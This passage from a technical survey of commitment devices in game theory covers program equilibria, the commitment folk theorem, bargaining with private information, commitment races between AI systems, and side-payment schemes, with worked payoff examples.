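The rule sets the players' payoffs when they can't all keep their promises, but it doesn't help them keep those promises. Someone also has to impose these payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a matcher and a mismatcher would both get 0, but no pair of moves gives both players 0, so an outsider would have to take the points away.

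Bastianello and Ismail also consider a milder rule for disagreements. If no profile keeps all the promises, each player gets his average payoff over the profiles in which at least one player keeps his promise. For the matcher and the mismatcher, this includes all four outcomes, so each gets (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2, which is more than the 1 each would get if both defected.

With four or more players, the harsh rule makes every profile an equilibrium, however bad it is. To see why, take four players with two moves each and divide them into two pairs. Everybody promises to play his part of some chosen profile as long as the others play theirs. In each pair, one member also promises to copy the other's move if someone outside the pair deviates, while the other promises to make a different move from his partner's. These two promises can't both be kept, so if anyone deviates, everybody gets the worst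 payoff. Bastianello and Ismail therefore turn to a stricter kind of equilibrium, which no group of players would want to leave together, but they show that some games have none.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that each player submit a computer program to play in their place. Each program receives the text of the other players' programs and then outputs a move. A pair of programs that are best replies to each other is a *program equilibrium*.

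Responding to a text avoids the shops' problem, but a program may use the text to work out the other program's move. If each program runs the other and copies its move, Row's program starts by running Column's, which starts by running Row's, and so on, so neither ever outputs a move.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) deals with this by assuming either that all programs stop or that a program that never stops counts as playing a default move, such as Defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) allows only sets of programs that always stop when they play each other. If the default is Defect, the two copying programs would defect, although they could also have kept their promises by cooperating.

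Programs can also avoid the loop by design. The simplest such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so it never has to run the other program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call this approach extremely fragile, because two slightly different versions of the same program will defect against each other.

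### A small chance of cooperating without looking

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. With a small probability ε, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its move.

Suppose two such programs meet and ε is 0.05. Each simulated program may simulate the other in turn, but the chain has a 5 per cent chance of ending at each step, so it contains 19 simulations on average. The last program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore cooperate.

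The small chance also leaves mutual cooperation as the only consistent outcome for two matchers. If p and q are the probabilities that the two programs cooperate, then p = 0.05 + 0.95q and q = 0.05 + 0.95p, and the only solution is p = q = 1. Without the 0.05, any p = q would be a solution. However, the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. With the payoffs used earlier, it gets 0.95 on average against a program that always defects, where a defector would get 1.

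With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so each run starts 1.9 new runs on average. About 95 per cent of the time, the simulations never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it makes its opening move. If there are T, it runs the programs on copies of the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Every simulated program then has a smaller count, so the simulations are at most T levels deep. The method requires a source of random numbers that all the programs can see.

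### Looking for a proof

A program can also try to prove what the other program will do without running it. *DupocBot* ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and it always stops because it checks only proofs up to a fixed length. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. It can't be exploited, because its proof system proves only true statements.

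DupocBot's behavior against its own copy is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell proved in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that the two cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough, though one might expect an endless regress and mutual defection.

The proof uses Löb's theorem from logic, which states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can prove S. Let S be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If a short enough proof of S exists, the search will find it and DupocBot will cooperate, which makes S true. The system can prove this from the program's text. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that a short enough proof of S exists, so DupocBot finds it and cooperates.

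The three programs compare as follows, if DupocBot's limit is high enough:

| | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compares texts** | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| **Simulates, with ε = 0.05** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates 5% of the time |
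| **DupocBot** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

A small change to the wording of a proof-based promise can reverse its effect. *CupodBot* cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though CupodBot sounds friendlier than DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues explain this by symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, and the same swap turns DupocBot's text into CupodBot's. Since two DupocBots cooperate, two CupodBots must defect.

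The same symmetry settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which had been an open problem. They must play opposite moves, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues also checked this result by computer. Both programs keep their promises as written, but neither matches the other's move. CupodBot cooperates because no proof that DupocBot defects is short enough for it to find.

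Proofs may also be impractical. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the other program is a large neural network, proving anything about what it will do may be difficult or impossible, whereas a program that simulates its opponent only needs to be able to run it.

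## Which outcomes can conditional promises enforce?

Two players can keep a pair of conditional promises and still have no reason to make them. The divorcing couple described earlier show how the incentives work. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough one, or do without a lawyer and either cooperate or defect. Kalai and colleagues set out what happens in all sixteen cases. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, and with Row's move and payoff first, the table is:

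| | Column hires a flexible lawyer | Column hires a tough lawyer | Column cooperates himself | Column defects himself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row hires a flexible lawyer** | (C,C): 3, 3 | (D,D): 1, 1 | (D,C): 4, 0 | (D,D): 1, 1 |
| **Row hires a tough lawyer** | (D,D): 1, 1 | (D,D): 1, 1 | (D,C): 4, 0 | (D,D): 1, 1 |
| **Row cooperates himself** | (C,D): 0, 4 | (C,D): 0, 4 | (C,C): 3, 3 | (C,D): 0, 4 |
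| **Row defects himself** | (D,D): 1, 1 | (D,D): 1, 1 | (D,C): 4, 0 | (D,D): 1, 1 |

If Column hires a flexible lawyer, Row gets 3 by doing the same, 1 by hiring a tough lawyer or defecting himself, and 0 by cooperating himself. The same holds for Column, so both hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium. Against Column's other three choices, nothing gives Row more than the flexible lawyer does, so Row can't regret hiring one. Both hiring tough lawyers is also an equilibrium, but it leaves each spouse with 1.

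Neither spouse has to hire a lawyer. Kalai and colleagues call a set of devices *voluntary* if each player can still make any of his original moves himself, and no device can react to which one he makes. Both lawyers in the table meet the second condition because they defect against a spouse without a lawyer, whether that spouse cooperates or defects.

### The commitment folk theorem

A pair of payoffs is *feasible* if it appears in a cell of the payoff table or is the average payoff from a lottery over cells. Kalai and colleagues proved that every two-player game with finitely many moves has a single set of voluntary devices that can support every feasible pair of payoffs giving each player at least his security level. Each such pair is the payoff of some Nash equilibrium of the game with devices, even though the players play the game only once.

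The lawyers can't prove this in general, because some games have no cell that both players like. In Kalai and colleagues' game of fight-or-relinquish, two players want the same thing:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting strictly dominates relinquishing, so without devices both players fight and get 2, which is also each player's security level. No cell gives both players more than 2. If they tossed a coin to decide who relinquishes, each would get 5 on average, but the loser would rather fight. The players therefore need a lottery that neither can rig and a device that carries out the result.

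In the proof, each player submits a sealed form with three entries:

1. a plan, which lists a probability for every cell of the table (or a blank, if he wants no plan),
2. a number between 0 and 1,
3. a fallback move.

If both forms name the same plan, the device adds the two numbers, drops any whole-number part, and uses the remaining fraction to pick a cell according to the plan's probabilities. If the forms name different plans or either form is blank, both players make their fallback moves.

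Suppose both players name the plan in which Row alone fights with probability 1/2 and Column alone fights with probability 1/2. Row fights if the fractional part of the sum of their numbers is at most 0.5, and Column fights otherwise. If Row writes 0.7 and Column writes 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and its fractional part is 0.3, so Row fights and gets 10, and Column gets 0.

If Column picks his number at random, Row can't improve his chances through his own choice, because the fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever Row writes. For example, if Row always writes 0.9, he wins when Column's number lies between 0.1 and 0.6, which happens half the time.

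Row also gains nothing by naming a different plan or none. Column has drawn his fallback move from the mixed strategy that keeps Row's payoff as low as possible. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single opponent can hold a player to his security level but no lower. The plan gives Row at least that much, so he has no reason to leave it, and the same argument applies to Column. In fight-or-relinquish the punishment is to fight, so a player who refuses the plan gets at most 2 instead of 5.

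The device must not let a player react to the other's fallback move. Kalai and colleagues show why with a variant in which players can fight in style A or style B. When both fight, one player gets 3 if the styles match and 1 if they differ, and the other gets the reverse. A punisher therefore has to pick his style at random, as in Matching Pennies. If the other player's device could respond to that style, it would always choose the winning reply, so the other player would get 3 and the punishment would fail.

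Under the theorem, the two firms described earlier can also collude. Plain promises could not get both firms to make 3 units, the outcome with the highest total profit, 36. If its rival floods the market by making 6 units, a firm can still earn 9 by making 3, so its security level is 9. Kalai and colleagues note that their results extend easily to games with infinitely many moves. The firms can therefore divide the 36 in any way that gives each at least 9. At one extreme, firm 1 makes 4.5 units and earns 27, while firm 2 makes 1.5 and earns 9.

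### The limit on voluntary promises

In the prisoner's dilemma, Column won't sign a plan in which Row defects and Column cooperates for certain. He would get 0 from it, and he can get at least 1 by leaving his form blank and defecting.

In every game, a player can leave his form blank and play the strategy that guarantees his security level. Since no device can react to his move, he gets at least that much. So no equilibrium leaves anyone below his security level, and the folk theorem describes the reachable payoffs exactly.

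The argument depends on the other player's device being unable to read an uncommitted move. If Column's device could read one in Matching Pennies, Row would lose 1 whenever he played without a device, although his security level is 0. Kalai and colleagues rule this out by assumption. *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes, 2009) lets firms write any contract that a formal language can express, including contracts that respond to the text of a rival's contract. Szentes found that punishments could still depend only on who had deviated, not on the deviator's contract.

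A lottery can include an outcome that one player would reject if it were certain. Suppose the plan in the prisoner's dilemma has Row defect against a cooperating Column with probability x, and has both cooperate otherwise. On average, Row then gets 3 + x and Column gets 3(1 − x), which is at least 1 as long as x is no more than 2/3. At x = 2/3, Row gets 3.67 and Column gets 1. The reachable payoffs fill a four-sided area with corners at (1,1), (3.67,1), (3,3) and (1,3.67).

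The limit applies to the average payoff before the draw. With x at 2/3, Column gets 0 two times out of three and would withdraw once he saw that result, but he can't because the device moves for him.

Weaker contracts can enforce fewer outcomes. In Celik and Peters's *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, contracts are void if the players do not agree, and everyone is then free to choose any move. If the two firms' contracts were void, they would go back to making 4 units each and earning 16. Neither firm would then sign a contract worth less than 16 to it, whereas a rival committed to flooding the market could push its profit down to 9.

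### Programs, agents and mediators

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had already proved a folk theorem for players who submit programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, both submit the text-comparing program described earlier. A player who submits something else gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. For a general game, the program contains a target strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. It compares the submitted texts with its own one by one and, if it finds one that differs, plays its part in punishing the player who submitted it.

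These programs may choose moves at random, but only independently of each other. In fight-or-relinquish, if both programs fight with probability p, each player gets 2p² + 10p(1 − p) = 10p − 8p² on average. The best p is 5/8, which yields only 3.125. At that probability, both programs fight 39 per cent of the time and both relinquish 14 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues attribute the gap between 3.125 and 5 to Tennenholtz considering only equilibria in which players don't randomise their choice of program.

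Independent randomisation is not a limitation in the prisoner's dilemma. For Row to get 3.67 and Column to get 1, only Row has to randomise. His program cooperates with probability 1/3, while Column's always cooperates.

In fight-or-relinquish, a mediator who can only advise the players, as in a correlated equilibrium, does not improve the outcome. Neither player would follow advice to relinquish, so both fight.

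Players can also hire agents under public contracts. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai proved a folk theorem for this case in *Observable Contracts* (1991). According to Kalai and colleagues, the theorem covers any cell of the table that both players prefer to some equilibrium without randomisation. This includes mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but no cell of fight-or-relinquish.

This table gives the highest payoff that both players can get at once by each method:

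| | Prisoner's dilemma | Fight-or-relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **No promises** | 1 | 2 |
| **Mediator's advice** | 1 | 2 |
| **Agents with public contracts** | 3 | 2 |
| **Programs** | 3 | 3.125 |
| **Commitment devices** | 3 | 5 |

The table leaves out one advantage of agents over Kalai and colleagues' devices. Fershtman and colleagues show that an efficient outcome can be the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with agents. With the devices, there is always an equilibrium in which both players leave their forms blank and defect.

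### More than two players

With three or more players, the strength of a punishment depends on whether the punishers can coordinate. Suppose player 1 chooses L or R, and players 2 and 3 each choose A or B. Player 1 gets 0 if he plays L and both others play A, or if he plays R and both others play B. Otherwise he gets 1.

If players 2 and 3 toss separate coins, they both play A a quarter of the time, so player 1 gets 3/4 on average whichever move he makes. No pair of independent strategies can hold him below 3/4. If they share one coin and both play A on heads and B on tails, he gets only 1/2 on average. That is his security level, since he can guarantee 1/2 by tossing his own coin.

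Tennenholtz's theorem holds for any number of players, but the punishers in his programs randomize independently, so player 1 always gets at least 3/4. Kalai and colleagues extend their own theorem by letting the punishers use a joint lottery like the one in the proof, so player 1's payoff can be as low as 1/2. Both theorems concern Nash equilibrium, so they ensure only that no player gains by deviating alone, and two players might still gain by deviating together.

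### Why a short list of devices is rarely enough

The proof uses infinitely many devices, because the players can name any probabilities and write any number between 0 and 1. A finite set is enough if the players accept limited precision, such as whole percentages. Reaching every payoff pair in the theorem exactly usually requires infinitely many. Kalai and colleagues proved that, in games whose payoffs are rational numbers, a finite set suffices only if the reachable payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes.

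The prisoner's dilemma fails this test because its area has sloping sides. Take the side from (3,3) to (3.67,1). An equilibrium with payoffs on this side can mix only the outcomes (3,3) and (4,0), since any other outcome would move the average off the side. Along the side, Column loses 3 points for every point Row gains. The players' interests are therefore directly opposed, as in a zero-sum game, so each player has only one equilibrium payoff in such a game. A finite set of devices contains finitely many games of this kind, so it can reach only finitely many of the infinitely many points on the side.

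An exception is a game in which each player decides whether the other gets 1 or 0. Nobody can affect his own payoff, so every profile is already an equilibrium. The reachable payoffs form a square, and the players need no devices to reach any of them.

### Promises between players with secrets

So far the players have known each other's payoffs. Conditional promises can also pass on private information. In an example by Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and two people must meet there to dig it up. One lives at the first place and the other at the second, and each knows whether the treasure is at his home. If they can't communicate, their chance of digging it up is at most 2/3.

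Now suppose each player can choose between two commitment devices. The stubborn device commits the player to staying at home. The flexible device commits the player to going to the other's home if the other has chosen the stubborn device, and to the third place if the other has chosen the flexible one. Each player chooses the stubborn device if the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise, so they always meet at the treasure.

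These two have no reason to mislead each other, but players often do. Economists call what a player privately knows his *type*. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, proved that the payoffs players can reach by conditional commitments, made once they know their own types, are those that pass three tests:

- They are feasible.
- Every type of every player expects at least what he could get if the others punished him without knowing his type.
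- No player gains by pretending to be another type.

The third test, *incentive compatibility*, rules out many good outcomes. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 1, and a war would cost each 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks both cases are equally likely and makes a single offer.

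Country 2 expects 0.6 from war if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. If country 1 offers 0.3, the weak type accepts, leaving country 1 with 0.7, and the strong type fights, leaving it with an expected 0.2. The two types are equally likely, so country 1 expects 0.45. If it offers 0.6, both types accept and it gets 0.4. It therefore offers 0.3, and war occurs half the time.

Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. An attack there would raise country 1's payoff by 0.05 and lower country 2's by 0.2. A strong country 2 would then get an offer of 0.6 but lose 0.2 in the attack, leaving it with 0.4, so it prefers to fight.

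Suppose instead that country 2 can commit to admitting inspectors only if country 1 has committed not to attack the weak point and to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning. If country 1 refuses, country 2 will fight whatever the offer. Both commit, and there is no war. Country 2 gets 0.7 if strong and 0.4 if weak, 0.1 more than before in each case. Country 1 gets 0.3 or 0.6, an average of 0.45, as before. If it refused, it would expect only 0.35.

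Without inspectors, this split would fail Forges's third test, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong. Devices could then guarantee peace only by giving both types the same share. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the third test is unnecessary if players can verifiably disclose their types on conditions they choose, because players then don't have to rely on each other's claims. In the proof, the players who keep to the plan disclose their types to each other but not to a deviator, who might use the information to soften his punishment.

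Conditional disclosure is not always necessary. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier and longer version of the paper, considers a country 2 that can show its strength without showing its weak point. A strong country would reveal its strength unconditionally, and country 1 would conclude that a country that refused was weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect that some AI systems will be unable to separate the two kinds of information, for example if a system can prove something about itself only by sharing all of its code.

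In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2012) studied contracts that are written in a formal language and can respond to each other's text. They obtained a folk theorem when players have no private information and a smaller set of outcomes when they do. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, the set is smaller because these contracts disclose private information unconditionally, and a deviator can exploit it.

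Private information also breaks the equivalence between one-off commitment and repeated play. With complete information, both can achieve any feasible payoffs above the players' security levels. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* shows that when players have private information, the repeated game may have no equilibrium, even though the players could reach a solution by committing once.

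### Who supplies the devices?

Whoever runs the device in the proof doesn't need to know the players' payoffs, because the device only compares two plans and adds two numbers. But the players must trust that person to make their moves for them. Kalai and colleagues admit that their devices are mathematical constructs that may not be natural in practice. They leave open whether an outsider would supply such devices or the players would develop a shared language for commitments on their own.

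Plain promises about single decisions are sometimes enough. In *Sequential commitment games*, a mediator enforces only these promises and doesn't know the payoffs. Suppose two parties in a coalition vote on two laws in turn, and each law needs both parties' support. Each party strongly wants the law that the other would slightly prefer to block, which makes the vote a prisoner's dilemma. The party that decides second can promise to support the second law at the point where the first has passed. The first party then gets 3 by supporting the first law and 1 by blocking it, so both laws pass. Because the parties decide in turn, a promise about one decision works like a conditional promise.

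Players can also run a lottery without a mediator if a court will enforce their contract. Kalai and colleagues imagine two parents who both want custody of a child. The parent who gets custody has a payoff of 3 and the other has 2, but if both insist or both yield, each gets 0. Each parent submits a sealed envelope containing a 1 or a 2, along with a contract that gives custody to the first parent if the numbers match and to the second if they don't. If either parent picks a number at random, both have an average payoff of 2.5, whatever the other writes. Instead of using envelopes, each parent could publish a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Only the parent who made the number can practically tell which it is, and that parent can prove it later by revealing the factors.

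### How do players settle on the same plan?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a plan worth 3 to each player is an equilibrium, but so is a plan worth 3.67 to Row and 1 to Column, and so are infinitely many others. The players have to settle on the same one, as do the buyer and seller in the estate agent's office. Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine the buyer and seller signing the same contract without talking, but think it fairly likely if they can talk.

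Cheap talk should work well here by the two tests described earlier. If Row says he will name a certain plan and Column believes him, Row wants to name it. If Row meant to name another plan, he would not want Column to expect this one, because the mismatch would trigger the punishment. But talk doesn't settle which plan to choose when the players prefer different ones, as with the couple who disagreed about the opera and the boxing.

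A mismatch can leave both players worse off than they would be without devices. In the prisoner's dilemma with the extra move called Painful, each player can hold the other down to 0.5 by playing it. If both choose Painful as their fallback and then name different plans, each gets 0 instead of the 1 they would have got without devices. Players can avoid this risk by choosing milder fallbacks. Threatening to defect is enough to support mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3.

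The players don't have to sign identical texts, as long as each text identifies the other. Szentes constructs such a pair for two firms and one buyer. The buyer is equally likely to value firm 1's product at 8 and firm 2's at 5, or firm 1's at 6 and firm 2's at 9. Firm 1 promises to charge the first type of buyer 8 and the second type 10 if firm 2 has the matching contract, and 1 otherwise. Firm 2 promises to charge the first type 10 and the second type 9, on the same terms. Each type then buys the product it values more, at a price equal to that value. Without the contracts, firm 1 could cut its price to 5, sell to both types, and earn 5 on average instead of 4. With them, firm 2 would respond to that cut by charging 1.

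Contracts and programs that accept only one particular text are fragile in the way described earlier, so DiGiovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's simulating program to players with private information. The extended program accepts any program that acts as the plan requires, with the drawback that it occasionally discloses its owner's information to a player who doesn't disclose theirs in return.

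### How much must players see?

A conditional promise gives another player a reason to act only if that player knows about it. In *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (2002), Koçkesen and Ok cite Michael Katz's 1991 result that hiring agents under secret contracts leaves a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. They ask what happens when the other side can see that there is an agent but can't see the contract.

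In their example, a proposer makes either a low offer, which gives him 5 and the responder 1, or a high offer, which gives him 1 and the responder 5. If the responder refuses, both get 0. Without an agent, the responder accepts a low offer and gets 1. Suppose the responder can hire an agent at a total cost of 1. A tough contract pays the agent for refusing low offers and accepting high ones, while a weak contract pays the agent for accepting any offer. If the responder signs a tough contract and the proposer can see it, the proposer makes a high offer, and the responder gets 5 − 1 = 4.

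If the proposer sees the agent but not the contract, he has to guess its terms. A responder who pays for a weak agent and gets a low offer ends up with 0, which is less than he would get without an agent. The proposer can reason that nobody would do this, so the contract must be tough. He then makes a high offer.

There is another equilibrium, however, in which the responder doesn't hire anyone. If the proposer thinks that an unexpected agent has a weak contract with probability at least 1/5, a low offer is at least as good for him as a high one. Koçkesen and Ok argue that this belief is unreasonable, because hiring an agent takes time and thought and is unlikely to be a mistake. They prove for a wide class of games that, under stricter conditions on beliefs, the player who can hire an agent will do so and gain by it, provided that the agent is cheap enough.

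This result assumes that the responder and his agent can't change the contract once play has begun. After a low offer, both could gain by cancelling the tough contract and sharing the 1 that the proposer offered. If the proposer expected them to do this, he would make the low offer.

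## Can the power to make promises leave players worse off?

A tough agent helps the responder because only the responder can hire one. If both sides can bind themselves at the same time, they may both end up worse off than if neither could.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
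| **Row goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If only Row can promise never to swerve, Column swerves and Row gets 4. If both make this promise at the same time, they crash and each gets 0. Each would have done better without his own promise, because he could have swerved and got 1.

Rational players may take this risk knowingly. Suppose that without promises they would play the mixed equilibrium, in which each swerves half the time and expects a payoff of 2. Now suppose each can promise never to swerve, but must decide whether to promise without seeing the other's decision. If only one promises, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. In one equilibrium, each promises with probability 2/3. Promising then yields 4 × 1/3 on average, and not promising yields 1 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3, both about 1.33. Both drivers promise and crash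 four times out of nine, and each expects about 1.33 instead of 2. There are also equilibria in which only one driver promises, but the drivers may not know which of them it should be.

### Demands that clash

The bargainers in Crawford's 1982 model face a similar risk, since each demands a share before learning how much he would lose by backing down. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford found, perhaps surprisingly, that if large losses from backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement.

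A simplified version shows why. Two people divide a pie worth 1. Each names a share, then has a 10 per cent chance of being unable to back down. If the demands add up to more than 1, a free bargainer accepts what a stuck one leaves him, two free bargainers split the pie equally, and two stuck bargainers get nothing. If both demand half, each gets 0.5. If one demands everything while the other still demands half, he gets the whole pie when only he is stuck (9 per cent of the time), nothing when both are stuck (1 per cent), and half otherwise. He expects 0.54, so demanding half each is not an equilibrium. If the chance of getting stuck were 60 per cent, demanding everything would bring him only 0.44, so demanding half each would be an equilibrium.

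In 2008 the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen studied bargainers who pay a small cost to attempt a commitment. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, they showed that clashing attempts may be unavoidable if people can commit only before they negotiate and can't be sure of succeeding. Suppose that an attempt to claim the whole pie succeeds half the time, and that the other rules stay as above. Leaving out the small cost, the expected shares are:

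| | Column tries to commit | Column does not try |
|---|---|---|
| **Row tries to commit** | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| **Row does not try** | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Trying to commit is better whatever the other does, just as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma. So both try, a quarter of the negotiations fail, and each expects 0.375 instead of 0.5. The bargainers can't reliably protect themselves by both committing to exactly half, because someone who expects the other to claim only half will get half anyway. He will therefore skip the attempt to save its cost, and the other can then claim everything.

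If attempts to commit never fail, there are two equilibria in which one bargainer takes the whole pie. In a third, each bargainer is so likely to try that the other's gain from trying only just covers the cost. If an attempt costs 1 per cent of the pie, each tries 98 per cent of the time, so both commit and lose the pie 96 per cent of the time.

Bargainers lose less if commitments wear off. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, assume that commitments wear off at random moments. The bargainers first commit to incompatible demands and then wait until one of them is free to give in, so they lose time but eventually reach a deal. The deal is more equal when commitments wear off faster. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, finds that as both players' power to commit shrinks to nothing, the outcome approaches the one that maximises a weighted product of their gains.

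In larger groups, whether commitment can lead to waste depends on the voting rule. According to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, a wasteful equilibrium always exists if a deal needs everyone's consent. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave out a member who has committed to an excessive demand.

### Racing to commit first

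In Chicken, the first driver to throw out his steering wheel wins if the other driver notices in time. The online essay *The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents who care only about consequences therefore have a reason to commit as early as possible. It calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. The order of commitments depends on who learns of the other's commitment before making his own, and it can differ from the order in time.

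Hasty commitments are dangerous because even well-meant ones can clash. In the essay's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anybody who makes unfair demands, but they end up at war because they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most he could get. Suppose they have ten units to divide, and player 1 can use at most five. The Nash solution gives each player 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of his maximum, which is 3.33 for player 1 and 6.67 for player 2. If each has committed to the rule that favours him, their demands add up to 11.67, which is more than the ten units available.

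One objection is that sensible agents would foresee the disaster and choose better commitments. The essay replies that they would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing before the others, when it still knows too little to choose well. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. The essay replies that people guard their reputations and find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas a program may be able to rewrite its own code. People also do fight where no authority restrains them.

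The argument is weaker if the other side does not give way. An early commitment gains nothing against a player who has already committed to resisting, and in Dutta's model of bargaining with known costs, a greedy demand strengthens the opponent. But the two AI systems had both committed to resisting, so a general policy of resistance doesn't prevent the clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that AI systems able to read each other's code may find aggressive commitments more credible and so more tempting, but may also be able to verify cooperative ones. The essay's author is not certain that the problem is big.

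### Offers of payment

Players can also bind themselves to pay each other, which works in the prisoner's dilemma where plain promises fail. Suppose Row commits to pay Column 2 if Column cooperates. Column then gets 5 by cooperating and 4 by defecting if Row cooperates, or 2 and 1 if Row defects, so Column cooperates. Row defects, gets 4 and pays Column 2, so each ends up with 2 instead of the 1 they would get without the offer. If Column also makes Row the same offer, both cooperate, the payments cancel out, and each gets 3.

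*Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (Goranko and Turrini, 2018) works through a similar example and also describes a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection pays each player 3 and mutual cooperation pays each 4. To get Column to cooperate, Row would have to pay more than 3, which would leave him with less than 2 of the 5 he gets by defecting against a cooperator. So neither player wants to make the first offer, but one of them can offer to pay on condition that the other makes the same offer in return.

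Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, found that binding offers of payment do not always lead to efficient outcomes, even if everybody knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing. They can even destroy an efficient equilibrium that the players already had. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this with a lopsided version of Chicken:

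| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The outcome with the highest total payoff is an equilibrium in which Row swerves and gets 1 while Column goes straight and gets 2. But suppose Row commits to pay Column 20 if this outcome occurs. The payoffs become −19 and 22, so Row now does better by going straight whatever Column does. Column anticipates this and swerves. Row gets 2 instead of 1, Column gets 0 instead of 2, and the total falls from 3 to 2. Row never pays the 20, because he promised it only to make swerving worse for himself than going straight.

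Column could do the same by promising to pay Row 20 if Column swerves and Row goes straight. Either player can therefore secure 2 if the other promises nothing. No outcome gives both players 2, so if neither made an offer, at least one would gain by making one. If both make these offers at the same time, going straight is dominant for both, and they crash.

### Paying in small steps

Geffner and his co-authors' remedy resembles step-by-step disarmament. Players commit to payments over many rounds, with a cap on what each can add per round, and the process continues only if everybody agrees. When somebody stops it, they play the game with the payments promised so far. In one of their examples, Row would gain a lot from an outcome that hurts Column:

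| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Row plays B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The only equilibrium is (A,A). Row could make (B,B) an equilibrium by promising Column just over 1 for it. But Column would still get less than 0 there, and Row would have no reason to offer more.

With a cap of 1 per round, Row can promise Column 1 more for (B,B) in each of six rounds, which changes the payoffs there from 10, −3 to 4, 3. The players then stop making promises and play (B,B). If either departs from the plan, they stop at once and play (A,A), where both get 0. Row therefore keeps raising the promise, even though (B,B) becomes an equilibrium after the first increase. The cap keeps this threat credible, because each player would lose 2 by switching to B at (A,A), and promises of at most 1 per player can't make up for that loss.

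Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from certain degenerate cases, this method can take the players from any Nash equilibrium to any division of the highest possible total that makes everyone better off. The theorem does not determine which division they will choose. Row, for example, would rather stop after four payments, with 6 for himself and 1 for Column. Geffner and colleagues suggest fixing a default division, such as equal shares of the gain, in case the players fail to agree. They also note that bad equilibria can't be much worse than those of the original game, because anyone can end the process after the first small payments. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, more efficient equilibria of a certain type survive when two players alternate their offers than when they make them simultaneously.

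### Payments and advice

Payment promises can also backfire when one player advises another. In an example from Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, an adviser knows which of two equally likely states holds, and a client chooses between 0 and 1. The adviser's payoff comes first:

| | Client chooses 0 | Client chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **State L** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **State R** | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

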